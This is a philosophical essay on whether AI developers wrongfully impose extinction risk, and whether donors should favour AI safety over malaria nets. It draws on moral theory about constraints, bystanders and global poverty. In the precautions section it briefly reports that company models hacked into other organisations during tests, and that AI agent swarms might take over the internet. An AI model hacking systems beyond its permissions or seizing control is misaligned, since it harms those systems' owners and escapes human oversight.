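Another candidate is the agreement people would give if asked. Decker, in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*, believes that everyone now alive would take some risk of death in exchange for immortality. If the risk were low enough, many surely would. But Bostrom admits that few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Some people have already refused. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who is 58 and by Bostrom's reckoning old enough to gain from an early launch, calls Bostrom's case for speed abhorrent and fears that AI will kill him before he is 65. A surgeon may guess what an unconscious patient would want in an emergency, but can't ignore a conscious patient's refusal.

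### Precautions and compensation

A developer could still defend itself by showing that it had taken every reasonable precaution, but the heads of two leading companies have made that defence difficult. According to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026), Amodei said in September that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within a year unless companies spent more time on safeguards. Altman wrote that development "should be slower than it otherwise could be". Both companies had disclosed in July that their models hacked into other organisations during tests, although some observers pointed out that people had switched off some of the guardrails.

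Developers do take precautions. Anthropic, for instance, has blocked attempts to use its models for research that could lead to biological weapons, and has strengthened its safeguards. But precautions that would be more than enough for an ordinary product may be far too weak for a machine that could kill everyone. Carlsmith thinks no developer has a plan that would reduce the risk to a level a prudent civilisation would accept. If he and the two executives are right, the companies have a safer alternative, at least if they act together, and have not yet taken it.

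Developers could not compensate anyone after an extinction, because there would be no one left to receive payment and no company, insurer or court to arrange it. The prospect of paying damages therefore can't deter anyone from causing an extinction, though it may deter a factory owner from being careless. A developer could compensate people only in advance, by giving them something for bearing the risk. Useful products might count towards this, but nobody has negotiated how much compensation is due, and many of the people at risk have received little or nothing.

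### Two excuses: ordinary risks and sincere beliefs

Decker's main reply to believers in constraints is that they impose risks too. They drive to work, though they might run someone over, and they give each other the flu. Decker thinks that if they accept these risks but reject those of AI development, they must be arguing about how much risk is acceptable, and have therefore become consequentialists.

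Decker is right that an act can't be wrong just because it has some chance of killing someone. But a person can think that a large risk requires stronger reasons than a small one without being a consequentialist, because they can still deny that a greater total benefit is enough to override someone's objection. A 10% chance of death is also 60,000 times the sleeper's chance in the safer game of roulette, and playing even that game seemed wrong. Most people can take part in the exchange of risks that makes driving acceptable, while only a few companies can build the most capable AI.

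Decker also argues that extinction only changes when people die, since they would all have died anyway. But this is true of every murder too, and the fact that Wilfred will die some day does not entitle Maria to run him over now.

A developer might instead say that it sincerely thinks the risk is tiny. If it is right, this is a good defence against the roulette charge, which weakens as the risk falls. At one in a million, the danger to each person would be closer to that of a neighbour's toaster, and modest benefits could justify it. At 0.1%, the figure Greaves and MacAskill used, the expected number of deaths among people alive today would still be eight million, but it would be far easier to argue that medical benefits justify the risk than it is at 20%.

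A developer's sincere belief that the risk is low does little to justify imposing it. A man who fires a loaded revolver at a sleeper, sure that it is empty, may deserve less blame than one who knows it is loaded, but he should have checked, and the sleeper was in just as much danger. Judging developers only by what they believe would also favour those who avoid estimating the risk. Amodei would look worse for giving a high estimate than a rival who had never tried to make one. It makes more sense to judge developers by the level of risk that the available evidence supports.

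Uncertainty about the risk doesn't excuse developers. If, as Altman holds, a 10% risk is unacceptable and nobody knows how to estimate the risk, then he can't be confident that it is below 10%. Russell believes that the heads of the biggest companies understand the dangers, Courthouse News reported. LeCun may sincerely and reasonably believe that the odds are lower, but executives who have put the risk in double digits can hardly use that defence.

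### Whether someone else would build it anyway

Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence now is that someone else may do so otherwise. Developers often talk as if this were certain. Amodei (2026), in *The Adolescence of Technology*, called humanity's passage to powerful AI "both turbulent and inevitable", though CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026) reported that by September he was describing the speed of progress as a "warning sign that we need to slow down". Some powerful people don't want to slow down. *AI leaders clash over safety fears* (Martindale, 2026) reported that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, Chinese authorities and the US president all dismissed that month's warnings as fearmongering.

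The defence combines two claims that need separate answers. A developer may mean that nothing would change if it stopped, or that its participation makes the outcome safer.

Suppose A knows that if he does not fire a revolver at the sleeping B, C will fire an identical one. A's restraint would not help B, but it is still wrong for A to fire. An arms trader who sells to a murderous dictator can likewise say that someone else would make the sale, and this excuse fails for the same reason. A moral constraint limits what an agent may do to people, even when someone else is ready to do the same thing. Otherwise, two gunmen could each cite the other's readiness to shoot, and both would be innocent.

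The claim may also be false. According to The European Conservative's *Top Scientist*, Russell thinks the head of an AI company can't stop alone, because investors would dismiss him. That shows how little one executive can do, but a company that stopped would at least remove one competitor and might make it easier for others to slow down. Altman told Shontell that he would have no problem standing up to his investors if he needed to halt development.

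Suppose that C is about to fire a revolver at B with three bullets in its six chambers. A can't stop C or warn B, but can take C's place with a revolver that holds one bullet. By firing, A reduces B's chance of dying from 50% to about 17%. It is much harder to say that A wrongs B, who would have every reason to want A to take C's place. The constraint against Maria killing Wilfred to save two other people does not clearly apply, because A endangers the same person he protects rather than sacrificing one person for others. He also doesn't offset one kind of danger with a different kind of benefit, as happens in the ambulance case.

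So making the outcome safer could justify imposing a risk on people who have not agreed to it, at least on views that allow exceptions to constraints. But an AI company normally joins its rivals rather than replacing one. If A sits down beside C and both fire, B's chance of dying rises from 50% to about 58%. To make the world safer, a new company must change its rivals' behavior enough to outweigh the risk from its own systems and from a faster race.

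Carlsmith believes that Anthropic probably meets this condition. The company can publish safety research on the most capable models, set standards that other companies copy, and press for regulation. He feels worse when he imagines the industry without Anthropic. But he is less sure of this view than he would like, and is wary of arguments that rely on the company doing the right thing when that would badly damage its business. Any developer, including the least careful, can claim to be more careful than its rivals.

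A company that uses this defence should support an enforceable agreement under which everyone stops, and keep to it, because its reason for building depends on others refusing to stop. Carlsmith accepts this, and adds that a time may come when Anthropic should stop developing frontier AI even without an agreement. He doesn't think it has to do so now, because some competitors would continue regardless.

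The defence that someone else would build the technology anyway works, if at all, only for individual companies. AI developers as a group can't use it, because anyone who built the technology would be one of them. If the risk is anywhere near 10% and waiting would reduce it substantially, the developers are together imposing a danger that none of the other defences justifies, even if one company makes that danger smaller.

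## Whether bystanders have stronger reason to stop wrongdoing than to prevent natural harm

Suppose two children are drowning in separate ponds. One slipped on the bank, and a man pushed the other in and ran away. A passer-by can reach only one pond in time. If she has no more reason to save the child who was pushed than the one who slipped, it is hard to see why a donor should put AI risk first just because the developers are acting wrongly. Premise 3 of the argument from wrongful risk is that bystanders have stronger reason to stop a wrong than to prevent a comparable natural harm. The argument needs this premise because the developers are the ones acting wrongly, but its conclusion is about what donors should do.

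Most people would probably tell the passer-by to run to the nearer pond. But this case isn't a fair test of premise 3, because the push is over and she can no longer stop it. Segev, in *Should We Prevent Deontological Wrongdoing?*, describes a similar case in which a man is lying on a track and his body will stop a runaway trolley before it hits five other people. Whether a rescuer should pull him clear doesn't seem to depend on whether he fell or somebody pushed him. It isn't even obvious that it matters whether the push has just finished or is still going on when the rescuer arrives.

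To test the premise properly, we can suppose the passer-by arrives a minute earlier, when the man is about to push one child and the other is about to slip. This is also closer to the donor's situation, since AI developers are still building their systems.

### Why a rule against wrongdoing may not concern bystanders

A constraint forbids the man to push the child. Segev asks why it should give anybody else a reason to stop him. The harm to the child is one obvious reason, so Segev sets it aside by using wrongs that do more good than harm. In a case called Bridge, someone is about to push a man in front of a trolley, which will kill him but save five others. Believers in constraints think this is wrong. Suppose a bystander could prevent it by offering the would-be pusher a drink that puts him to sleep. Most people who think the push is wrong also think that she should offer the drink, although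 five people will then die instead of one. If they are right, she has a strong reason to prevent the wrong. Segev's puzzle is that the usual explanations of why the push is wrong don't account for her reason to prevent it.

One explanation is that the pusher does harm. But a bystander who keeps the drink in her bag only allows harm.

Another is that the pusher intends harm, since he uses the man's death as a means of saving the five. If the constraint covers only harm that people intentionally do, it again doesn't apply to the bystander. If it also covers harm that they intentionally allow, it has a strange result. A bystander who holds back so that the five will live acts wrongly, because she intends the man's death as a means, but one who is too lazy to open her bag doesn't break the constraint, because she doesn't intend his death.

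A third explanation is that the pusher uses the man without his consent. But using someone normally involves doing something to him, and the bystander does nothing. We could extend the idea to include leaving someone in danger when his death would help others, but then leaving a man on the track would be wrong even if he had simply fallen there, which Segev finds implausible.

On these theories, people should also bring about good results when doing so breaks no constraint. The bystander breaks no constraint by keeping the drink, and five people live if she keeps it. So the theories seem to imply that she would be wrong to prevent the push.

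Andreas Mogensen reaches a related conclusion in "Should We Prevent Optimific Wrongs?" (*Utilitas*, 2016). An optimific act is one with the best available results. Mogensen argues that if there is a morally important difference between acting and failing to act, people may be permitted to let others commit optimific wrongs that they must not commit themselves. Anyone who rejects this argument must hold that every wrong act gives people some reason to prevent it beyond the harm to its victims. Mogensen thinks it is a mistake to value preventing wrongs in this way.

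If AI developers' gamble is as bad as the previous section suggests, a bystander still has an ordinary reason to stop it, because doing so would save lives in expectation. Premise 3 is the further claim that the gamble's wrongness makes this reason stronger than the reason to prevent an equal natural harm.

### An arm against an arm and a finger

Segev tests this with a case called Wrongdoing/Misfortune, in which a bystander can prevent either a wrongful injury or an equally bad accidental one, but not both. Some people would stop the wrongdoer, while others see no reason to prefer either option. Segev then makes the accident slightly worse, so that without help one person will lose an arm through wrongdoing and another will lose an arm and a finger by accident. Here the bystander seems to have to prevent the greater loss.

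This limits how much the wrongness can add. If losing a finger is a twentieth as bad as losing an arm, the wrongness must add less than 5% to the reason for saving the arm. The wrongness could still break a tie, which may be why some people favour stopping the wrongdoer when the losses are equal.

*Acting Defensively for the Sake of Our Attacker* (Brownlee 2019) describes and criticises a similar example from Jeff McMahan that involves deaths. A bystander can either stop a murderer from pushing someone off a cliff, or stop someone else from accidentally walking off it and also save another person's leg. McMahan thinks it would be perverse to prevent the murder. He accepts that people have some reason to protect others from becoming murderers and to prevent evil as such, but thinks these reasons are easily outweighed.

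### Where an extra reason might come from

Brownlee thinks McMahan underrates the badness of wrongdoing. In her example, a bystander can prevent either the rape of an unconscious woman, who will never learn of it, or an accident in which someone else loses a leg. Brownlee is certain that the bystander should prevent the rape. She assumes that harm means the conscious experience of injury, and on this definition the woman suffers no harm. She concludes that even a wrong that harms nobody can matter more than a serious injury.

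That definition of harm is doubtful. Many people would say that the rape harms the woman terribly whether or not she finds out. If so, the bystander is choosing between a greater harm and a lesser one, and the case doesn't show that wrongness gives a bystander more reason to act when the harms are equal. A death from AI and a death from malaria are much closer to equal in harm. Minor wrongs also count against the idea that wrongdoing is always worth preventing for its own sake. Segev imagines a lie or a broken promise that affects no one, and finds it unreasonable to let another person be harmed to prevent it.

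Brownlee's more distinctive argument is that stopping an attack helps the attacker as well as the victim. Committing a murder damages the murderer's own life, and a reasonable person would much rather lose a leg than become guilty of murder. Brownlee thinks a bystander even has a duty to the attacker to stop him if this is possible without undue burden and without disabling him.

Sparing a wrongdoer guilt may well be a reason to stop someone from pushing a child into a pond, but it adds little to the case against AI developers. The companies employ a tiny fraction of the people they endanger, so even if stopping them spared every employee guilt, that benefit would be small beside eight billion people's interest in staying alive. Segev also doubts that a wrongdoer's moral record explains why people want to stop wrongs. In Bridge, people would want to stop the push even if someone had forced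 the pusher to do it, which would leave him with little guilt. Brownlee limits her analysis to sudden, one-off attacks, whereas developing AI takes years. She also thinks that saving lives comes first when the numbers are large, and that people should usually prevent a natural catastrophe before a smaller wrong.

The victim's rights may better explain why bystanders would have stronger reason to stop wrongdoing. Perhaps a person's right against being killed includes a claim that others protect her from killers. Segev replies that calling this a right restates the intuition without explaining it. A victim may defend herself partly because she is permitted to give special weight to her own life, but a stranger who steps in can't appeal to that permission. Children at risk of malaria, whom the donor could help instead, also have a claim to protection, so the argument works only if a claim to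 protection from wrongdoers is stronger than a claim to protection from disease, which is the point in dispute.

A theory could give bystanders stronger reason to stop wrongdoing by making it everyone's goal that people break fewer constraints. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that such theories are possible. Segev calls this a radical solution, since most people who accept constraints think that each person should be specially concerned with their own actions. If minimising killings were the only goal, Maria could permissibly run over Wilfred to stop the two other drivers.

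Carlsmith's objection that Wilfred loses the same thing however he dies also applies to premise 3. Carlsmith thinks that if an avalanche is going to crush Wilfred anyway, paying to make sure that no person started it does him no favour, and the money would be better given to his children. A defender of premise 3 might answer that Wilfred has reason to care about being wronged. Carlsmith finds this circular, because we can't explain why killing is a special wrong by pointing out that people care about being wronged. The defender's answer is fairer in a debate about premise 3 than in one about constraints, since premise 3 assumes that the act is wrong. But the defender still has to show that Wilfred should care a great deal. If he would give up nothing to die by accident rather than by murder, a stranger has little reason to pay for that on his behalf.

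There are also practical reasons to stop wrongs. Punishing one murderer may deter another, but deterrence doesn't work on natural causes of death such as malaria. Segev adds that crime makes people more anxious than accidents do. Brownlee thinks preventing a murder is often more important than preventing a natural death because of the trial, the prison sentence and the effects on both families. Those consequences wouldn't follow human extinction, since no courts or families would remain. Deterrence could matter more, for example if stopping one reckless company made others more careful. But a donor should already have included this effect when she estimated how far her money would reduce the risk, so she can't count it again as a special reason to oppose wrongdoing.

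### Chappell's paradox

Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher at the University of Miami, thinks that believers in constraints face a deeper problem. *The Cost of Constraints* (2021) sets it out with a case in which five people are each about to murder someone. A sixth person, the protagonist, could stop them all by killing one further victim. There are four possible outcomes:

| Outcome | What the protagonist does | Victims killed |
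|---|---|---|
| Five Killings | Nothing | 5 |
| One Killing to Prevent Five | Kills one person and stops the other murders | 1 |
| Failed Prevention | Kills one person to stop the other murders, but fails | 6 |
| Six Killings | Kills one person for fun | 6 |

If bystanders should want other people to respect constraints, they should prefer Five Killings to One Killing to Prevent Five, because the protagonist acts wrongly if he kills. Failed Prevention is at least as good as Six Killings, since the same people die and the protagonist at least meant well. The table therefore lists the four outcomes from best to worst, though the last two may be tied.

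Six Killings is worse than Five Killings by the badness of one additional murder, and the other two outcomes must fit within that gap. The difference in badness between Failed Prevention and One Killing to Prevent Five must therefore be smaller still, even though Failed Prevention contains five more murders. Anyone who takes murder seriously should think that the difference between success and failure is far larger than a single murder. Chappell (2022) concludes in *Preference and Prevention* that we must reject constraints.

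Kieran Setiya had already defended the preference for Five Killings. Setiya holds that once the only way to save the five is to kill someone else, the situation is already as bad as if they were going to die, and the extra killing only makes it worse. Chappell replies that, on this view, it hardly matters whether the five are saved.

Believers in constraints can avoid this problem by giving up the claim about bystanders and saying that the protagonist must not kill, but that everyone else should hope he does. Chappell calls this "quiet" deontology (deontology is the name for moral theories with constraints). In *Deontologists shouldn't vote*, he reports that almost every deontologist who commented on his argument accepted the quiet view. He thinks this should trouble them more than it does. Suppose a robot will push a man in front of a trolley to save five people if most of the votes cast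 by onlookers favor it. Quiet deontologists should abstain and let a lone utilitarian decide the vote, because they too want the five to live.

A donor who holds the quiet view can still oppose AI developers because they are likely to get people killed. But she would oppose an equally deadly asteroid just as strongly, so she can't accept premise 3. The paradox leaves room for a weaker view, on which a wrongful death is slightly worse than a natural one but one murder is still better than five. A donor who holds this weaker view could use wrongness to choose between causes that are otherwise equal.

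### What bystanders may do to a wrongdoer

Even if wrongness adds so little, stopping a murderer feels very different from preventing an accident, partly because bystanders may do things to a murderer that they may not do to anyone else. If a culpable attacker is about to kill an innocent person, it seems that a third party may kill the attacker when nothing else would stop him. In *Proportionality in War*, McMahan denies that better consequences justify this. The passer-by at the ponds may use force against the man who is about to push a child in, but she may not kill an innocent walker to reach the child who is about to slip.

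The man's conduct gives the passer-by more permissible ways to intervene, but it doesn't follow that the child he threatens has a stronger claim to be saved. If the passer-by can save either child just by shouting a warning, she doesn't need the extra permission, and the two children's claims look equal again.

Likewise, because AI companies are responsible for the danger from AI, a donor may support laws that cost them billions, within whatever limits apply to campaigners' methods. If campaigning for such laws also reduces risk substantially per dollar, she should raise her estimate of the lives her million would save.

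McMahan's cliff case shows why it matters who bears the burden of preventing wrongdoing. As Brownlee reconstructs his reasoning, an innocent person shouldn't have to lose a leg so that someone else can avoid becoming a murderer. When the donor chooses AI safety over nets, the burden falls on children who go without nets and have done nothing wrong, rather than on the companies.

### How people react to human-caused harm

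In four experiments reported in *Human and Nature‐Caused Hazards*, Siegrist and Sütterlin (2014) found that participants judged the same outcome, such as a number of dead birds, as worse when humans had caused it than when nature had. Participants also rated nuclear power more negatively than solar power when given identical information about the risks. The researchers attribute these judgments to the affect heuristic, the habit of judging something by the feelings it provokes, and call the resulting decisions biased.

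Related work points the same way. *Would you rather be injured by lightning or a downed power line?* reports that people who compared natural and artificial hazards of similar severity preferred the natural ones. It also cites a 1993 study by Daniel Kahneman and colleagues, in which people were more upset by environmental emergencies when humans had caused them.

In *Risky therefore not beneficial*, Efendic (2021) repeated an older test of the affect heuristic in two large studies. For all three technologies tested, people who thought a technology was risky also tended to think it had few benefits. But telling people that the benefits were low did not change how risky they thought a technology was. The results give some support to the affect heuristic, but the studies did not test whether the same harm seems worse when humans cause it.

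People seem to favour victims of natural disasters when they give money. *Donating to disaster victims* (Zagefka, Noor and colleagues, 2011) reports experiments in which participants were willing to give more after natural disasters, such as droughts, than after human-caused ones, such as civil wars. Participants read about a disaster with either a natural or a human cause, then said how much they blamed the victims. The Association for Psychological Science's *Donate to Help?* describes one version in which a tropical storm caused the disaster and another in which corrupt officials had built substandard dams.

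The likely explanation is that people blame the victims. *People give more when beneficiaries make an effort* (2007), UK Fundraising's account of four studies by Zagefka and Noor, reports that people gave more when they thought the victims were not responsible and were trying to help themselves. The studies asked about the 2004 tsunami, the conflict in Darfur and imaginary disasters. According to the British Psychological Society, the researchers advised charities to stress that civilians caught in a war had not started it. A later survey suggests that human causes can also put donors off in other ways. UK Fundraising reports that 90% of people with high climate anxiety were motivated to give to victims of climate-related disasters, compared with 58% of those with low anxiety, but that stressing a disaster's link to climate change made people less willing to give.

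These findings make it risky to rest premise 3 on a feeling that human-caused harm is worse, though they don't show what anyone ought to do. People also have that feeling about dead birds and nuclear power, and it doesn't reliably lead them to help the victims. They could be right to be angrier about a wrong without having any more reason to rescue its victim.

### How much extra weight the argument needs

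Suppose a sum of money can prevent either one natural death or 0.2 expected deaths from AI. If a death counts the same whatever its cause, the donor should prevent the natural one. Preventing the AI deaths would take priority only if a wrongful death counted more than five times as much as a natural one. The finger test suggests that wrongness adds at most a few percent to how much a death counts. A multiplier of five would mean letting four people die in an accident to prevent one murder.

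The donor's $1 million saves about 182 people if spent on nets. If the chance of catastrophe is 0.1%, the same money saves an expected 80 living people through AI safety, so a wrongful death would have to count about 2.3 times as much as a natural one for AI safety to match nets. If the chance is 5%, AI safety saves more people even without extra weight for wrongful deaths. Giving wrongful deaths 10% more weight would change the ranking only if AI safety work saved between about 165 and 182 people. The estimates are far too rough to establish that the true figure lies in so narrow a range.

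One might object that this calculation counts the wrong only when somebody dies. Playing Russian roulette on a sleeper wrongs him even if he survives, and AI developers may likewise be wronging everyone now, even if no catastrophe comes. This is a good reason to think that expected deaths leave something out. But suppose a bystander can either stop a man from firing at a sleeper with a revolver that has one bullet in its six chambers, or rescue a swimmer who has a 50% chance of drowning. She should surely save the swimmer, which suggests that the wrong doesn't make the sleeper's danger count three times as much as an equal natural danger. If the swimmer's chance of drowning were 20%, the answer would be less clear. A defender of premise 3 also can't simply add up small wrongs to eight billion people, because many who take rights seriously reject that kind of addition.

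The choice of what to fund also matters. A successful campaign to halt development would stop the wrong, while technical safety research would reduce it by making the developers' gamble less dangerous as they carry on. If people have a special reason to stop wrongdoing, that reason supports the campaign more directly than the research. For both options, the argument still depends on premise 4, that the deaths that nets prevent are natural harms.

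## Whether deaths from poverty are natural harms

Premise 4 of the argument from wrongful risk treats the malaria deaths that bed nets prevent as natural harms, because nobody created the parasite that causes malaria. But malaria kills mostly poor people, and their poverty depends partly on laws and institutions that other people chose. The political philosopher Thomas Pogge thinks that affluent countries harm poor people on a huge scale by imposing unjust institutions on the world. If he is right, both of the donor's options respond to wrongdoing, and premise 3 no longer favours AI safety.

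### The case that affluent countries do harm

Many people in rich countries believe they have a strict duty not to harm the poor and only a weak duty to help them. They also believe they aren't harming anyone. Pogge accepts that the duty not to harm is stricter, but denies that rich countries fulfil it.

Pogge (2007), in *Freedom from Poverty as a Human Right*, cites a 1999 report in *The Economist* that rich countries' average tariffs on manufactured goods were four times higher for imports from poor countries than for those from other rich ones. A UN agency estimated that poor countries could export $700 billion more a year by 2005 if rich countries opened their markets further. Pogge also criticises drug patents, which world trade rules require to give inventors a twenty-year monopoly. This makes most existing drugs too expensive for poor people and gives companies little reason to study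 the diseases poor people get. Regulators approved 1,393 new drugs from 1975 to 1999, only 13 of which treated tropical diseases.

The rules on resources and debt may do damage too. Other countries let whoever controls a government sell the nation's oil and borrow in its name. A general who seizes power can spend the money on his army and leave the debt to his successors, which makes a coup more tempting.

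Some former colonies have prospered under these rules while others have stayed poor. Pogge argues that the rules can still contribute to poverty, though many people conclude from this contrast that its causes must be local. He compares the countries to a class in which some students do much better than others. Differences between the students must explain the gap, but a bad teacher can still hold back the whole class.

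Whether the rules harm people depends on what we compare them with. In *Baselines for Determining Harm*, Pogge compares them with a minimally just order, which would fulfil everyone's human rights as far as is reasonably possible. He thinks that an extra 1% of the world's income would give poor people secure access to basic necessities, and that small reforms could achieve most of this.

In *Responsibilities for Poverty-Related Ill Health* (2002), Pogge argues that harms people inflict through the institutional rules they impose have more moral weight than similar harms they merely fail to prevent or mitigate. Some cases are hard to classify. Smokers damage their own health, for example, but the law permits cigarette companies to try to addict them. A less serious kind of involvement in a harm can still matter more if that harm is worse, affects more people or is easier to avoid.

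### Progress, fairness and blame

The philosopher Mathias Risse objects that nobody can know how poor people would have fared under a very different world order. He argues that we can compare the present only with the past, and by that standard the last few centuries have brought enormous improvements. Pogge replies that even if the proportion of people enslaved in the United States had been falling in 1845, and their treatment improving, those still enslaved would have had just as strong a claim to freedom.

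Risse answers that the law gave Black Americans an inferior status, whereas no law singles out the global poor. Pogge then imagines a system in which anyone who fails to repay a debt becomes a slave. This system singles out no group, but having fewer slaves over time would not justify it either. Pogge is right that progress doesn't excuse an avoidable injustice. But the comparison with slavery assumes that global rules keep people poor, and a child's poverty is much harder to trace to a tariff than a slave's captivity is to the law that enforces it.

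Alan Patten presses this difficulty in *Should We Stop Thinking about Poverty in Terms of Helping the Poor?*, arguing that Pogge has to choose between two accounts of a just order. On one account, international rules are just if they are fair, for example because every country lowers its tariffs equally. Pogge had put deaths from poverty at 18 million a year. If only two million people would die under fair rules, we could attribute the other 16 million deaths to the present rules. Patten finds such a figure incredible, because governments in poor countries might still neglect their poorest citizens, as even democracies that benefit from the present rules often do. Many people would therefore stay poor under fair rules, and rich countries would not be harming them.

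On the other account, an order is unjust whenever a feasible alternative would lift everyone out of severe poverty. Patten imagines two countries, Rich and Poor, that trade under fair rules. Some people in Poor lack necessities but would escape poverty if Rich kept its own markets open while letting Poor protect its industries. On this account, Rich counts as harming them by insisting on equal treatment. But wealthy citizens of Poor could also solve the problem through domestic reforms, so it seems unfair to blame Rich alone. Patten concludes that the account merely relabels a failure to help as harm.

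The donor can accept Patten's criticism and still doubt premise 4. Unfair tariffs may cause some deaths from poverty, even if they cause far fewer than Pogge suggests. Those deaths would not be natural harms, and charities that give out bed nets can't tell which of the children they protect would otherwise have died because of the tariffs.

### Enabling harm

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland take a middle position in *Responding to Global Poverty*, distinguishing enabling harm from both doing and allowing it. A country that sells arms to a dictator, for example, enables the dictator's killings by providing the means. According to Barry's *Précis of Responding to Global Poverty*, the two reject Pogge's comparison of affluent people with a negligent driver who hits someone, but think affluent people may enable poverty through trade and other policies. They regard enabling harm as less serious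 than doing it, though usually much more serious than allowing it.

In *Harm, responsibility, and enforceability* (2019), a reply to critics, Barry distinguishes doing or enabling harm from failing to rescue and from exploitation by the complaint the victim can make. A person can complain to someone who does or enables harm to her that she would have been fine if he had not been around. She can't say this to someone who merely fails to rescue her, or to an employer who exploits her poverty by offering a bad job. Barry and Øverland think many of Pogge's examples are really cases of exploitation, which is wrong but gives rise to a less strict duty than doing or enabling harm.

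This position also undermines a sharp contrast between AI risk and poverty. Some deaths from poverty may involve people doing harm, others people enabling it, and others people wrongly failing to help. Barry and Øverland think that people must accept moderate costs to save others from severe need, and that most affluent people don't. If they are right, many children die of malaria partly because other people act wrongly, even if trade rules don't contribute to their deaths.

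### Malaria

Malaria fits premise 4 better than most effects of poverty. Patents may help explain why there are few new drugs for it, but not why a family lacks a $6 net. The family needs money, or a government or charity that will provide the net. On Pogge's scale, most malaria deaths probably belong with the harms that institutions fail to mitigate rather than those they inflict.

A defender of premise 4 could therefore restate it as the claim that AI developers actively endanger people, while those who could pay for bed nets mostly let children die. But the defender would then have to revise premise 3 to claim that bystanders have stronger reason to stop wrongful acts than wrongful failures to help. That is harder to defend than a general preference for stopping wrongs. If a man holding a rope refuses to throw it to a drowning child, his refusal is also a wrong that a passer-by could correct.

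### Climate damage

Climate damage is a clearer case of harm by affluent countries. They burned much of the coal and oil that warmed the planet, and Pogge thinks they should pay for the effects on the poor. The large number of polluters doesn't excuse any of them. Barry imagines ten people who each tip a load of waste into a river and together poison Sally, who lives downstream. Any five loads would have killed her, so she would have died without any one person's waste, but each person still shares responsibility for her death.

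A country might reply that it emitted much of its carbon before anyone understood the danger. Suppose a man parks on a hill, with no reason to suspect that his handbrake is faulty. The car starts to roll towards a child, and he can still jump in and stop it. If he does nothing, he fails to prevent a death, as a passer-by might, but his own car kills the child. Philosophers call this letting oneself do harm. He seems to have a stronger duty to act than the passer-by, and should make a greater sacrifice if necessary, even though he did nothing wrong when he parked.

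If past emissions are like the rolling car, a rich country that pays for flood defences abroad is preventing harm that it would otherwise do. A flood may be partly that country's responsibility even if it looks like a natural disaster. This gives the country a special reason to help people whom climate change endangers, but that reason applies to buying bed nets only where warming has increased the danger from malaria.

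### The 2025 cuts to American aid

In early 2025 the Trump administration paused American foreign aid and then cancelled many programmes. The Center for Global Development (2025), a research institute in Washington, estimated the resulting deaths by multiplying the fall in funding by the number of lives that each dollar normally saves. It assumed that saving a life costs $3,457 through health aid and $17,837 through humanitarian and food aid. It estimated between 500,000 and a million deaths from the fall in spending during the 2025 fiscal year, and between 670,000 and 1.6 million from the fall in new commitments.

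Much of the width of each range comes from the choice of comparison year. Health spending was $3.1 billion lower than in 2024 but only $0.8 billion lower than in 2023, so using 2023 instead of 2024 reduces the estimate for health aid alone from about 900,000 deaths to 255,000. The estimates also leave out money that other governments spent to fill the gap. For example, Nigeria added $200 million to its health budget, although American health aid to the country may have fallen by about $500 million.

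Other models also give high figures. The development news service Devex reported a Boston University researcher's estimate that cuts to health programmes had already killed more than 787,000 people. A study described by UCLA projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030. CIDRAP's *Global aid cuts could lead to 23 million deaths by 2030* reports a later projection that cuts by all donor countries would cause 9.4 million deaths if current trends continue and 22.6 million if the cuts become severe.

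Some later studies, which WKNO's *Some studies show tens of thousands have died from USAID cuts* (2026) reported on in July, found a much smaller toll. Hindustan Times' *How many people are dying as a result of USAID's demise?* (2026) also put the toll below academics' estimates, but above what Elon Musk admits. Models that agree can still share a mistake, such as assuming that officials cut effective programmes as deeply as wasteful ones. The Center for Global Development itself calls any estimate guesswork without better data from the ground, but has little doubt that many people have died. It points to northern Cameroon, where malaria deaths rose sharply after supplies of antimalarial drugs broke down.

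Whether the United States did this harm or allowed it depends on how we classify withdrawing aid. Jeff McMahan classifies such cases by who provided the protection and whether it still needs effort from that person. If a boy plugs a leaking dike with his finger and eventually walks away, he lets the people behind it drown. If a worker seals a broken chemical pipe and removes the seal a year later, he kills the people whose water the chemicals poison, because the seal would have held without further effort from him.

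Most health aid is like the boy's finger, because somebody has to keep paying for the new drugs that clinics need every month. Fiona Woollard's account supports the same answer. In an example Barry discusses, a boulder is rolling towards Victor and a parked car would stop it, but Bob drives the car away. Woollard thinks Bob does harm if the car is Victor's but allows harm if it is Bob's own. Barry says Bob enables harm in both cases, though taking Victor's car is worse.

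Barry's own test gives a less clear result. Patients would be better off if America had not withdrawn its aid, but many might have died sooner if it had never provided any. The case against the United States is stronger where local governments relied on American programmes instead of building their own. Patients there may be worse off than if America had never provided aid, and the abrupt withdrawal left little time to find another source of drugs.

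Allowing these deaths could still be wrong, especially if the government broke commitments that clinics relied on and that it could have kept at modest cost. If a child dies of malaria because drugs stopped arriving, the death has a natural cause but may also result from somebody's wrongdoing. Premise 4 does not account for this possibility.

### When the donor shares responsibility

Even if an American donor's government has wrongfully contributed to deaths from poverty, it doesn't follow that she has. Steinhoff (2012), in *Why 'We' Are Not Harming the Global Poor*, criticises Pogge for moving too quickly from the responsibility of states to that of individuals. Barry agrees that not every citizen is responsible but thinks those who support a harmful policy are. If eight members of a group of ten vote to hire a hitman, all eight share the blame, even though six votes would have been enough.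 A donor who campaigned against the aid cuts is more like one of the two who voted no.

If the donor does share responsibility, she is no longer a bystander to poverty. In the case of the two ponds, suppose the man who pushed the child in can now save either child. Surely he should save the one he pushed. Barry thinks that someone who carelessly knocks a person into a pool must make very large sacrifices to save them, while someone who carelessly fails to warn them need not. A duty to stop or repair one's own harm can therefore demand much more than a bystander's duty to stop harm done by somebody else. For this donor, an argument that starts from the wrongness of AI development could favour direct aid, unless she has also contributed to the danger from AI.

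Such a duty is owed to the people she helped to harm, and a family in the Democratic Republic of the Congo may not be among them. She might also fulfil it better by campaigning to change a trade rule or restore an aid budget than by buying nets. Evidence about who caused what will rarely be conclusive. Barry and Øverland think that affluent people facing this uncertainty should risk paying too much rather than too little, because underpaying would be the worse moral mistake.

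Even a clear duty of repair doesn't always come first. *If contractualism, then AMF*, a Rethink Priorities essay by Bob Fischer and an anonymous collaborator on how contractualists should rank causes, gives the example of Bill, who has maliciously thrown a rock through Ann's window. He can either fix the window or save Carl, a stranger, from a slow and agonising death. Although Ann has a claim of justice against Bill and Carl has only a claim of need, Bill should save Carl.

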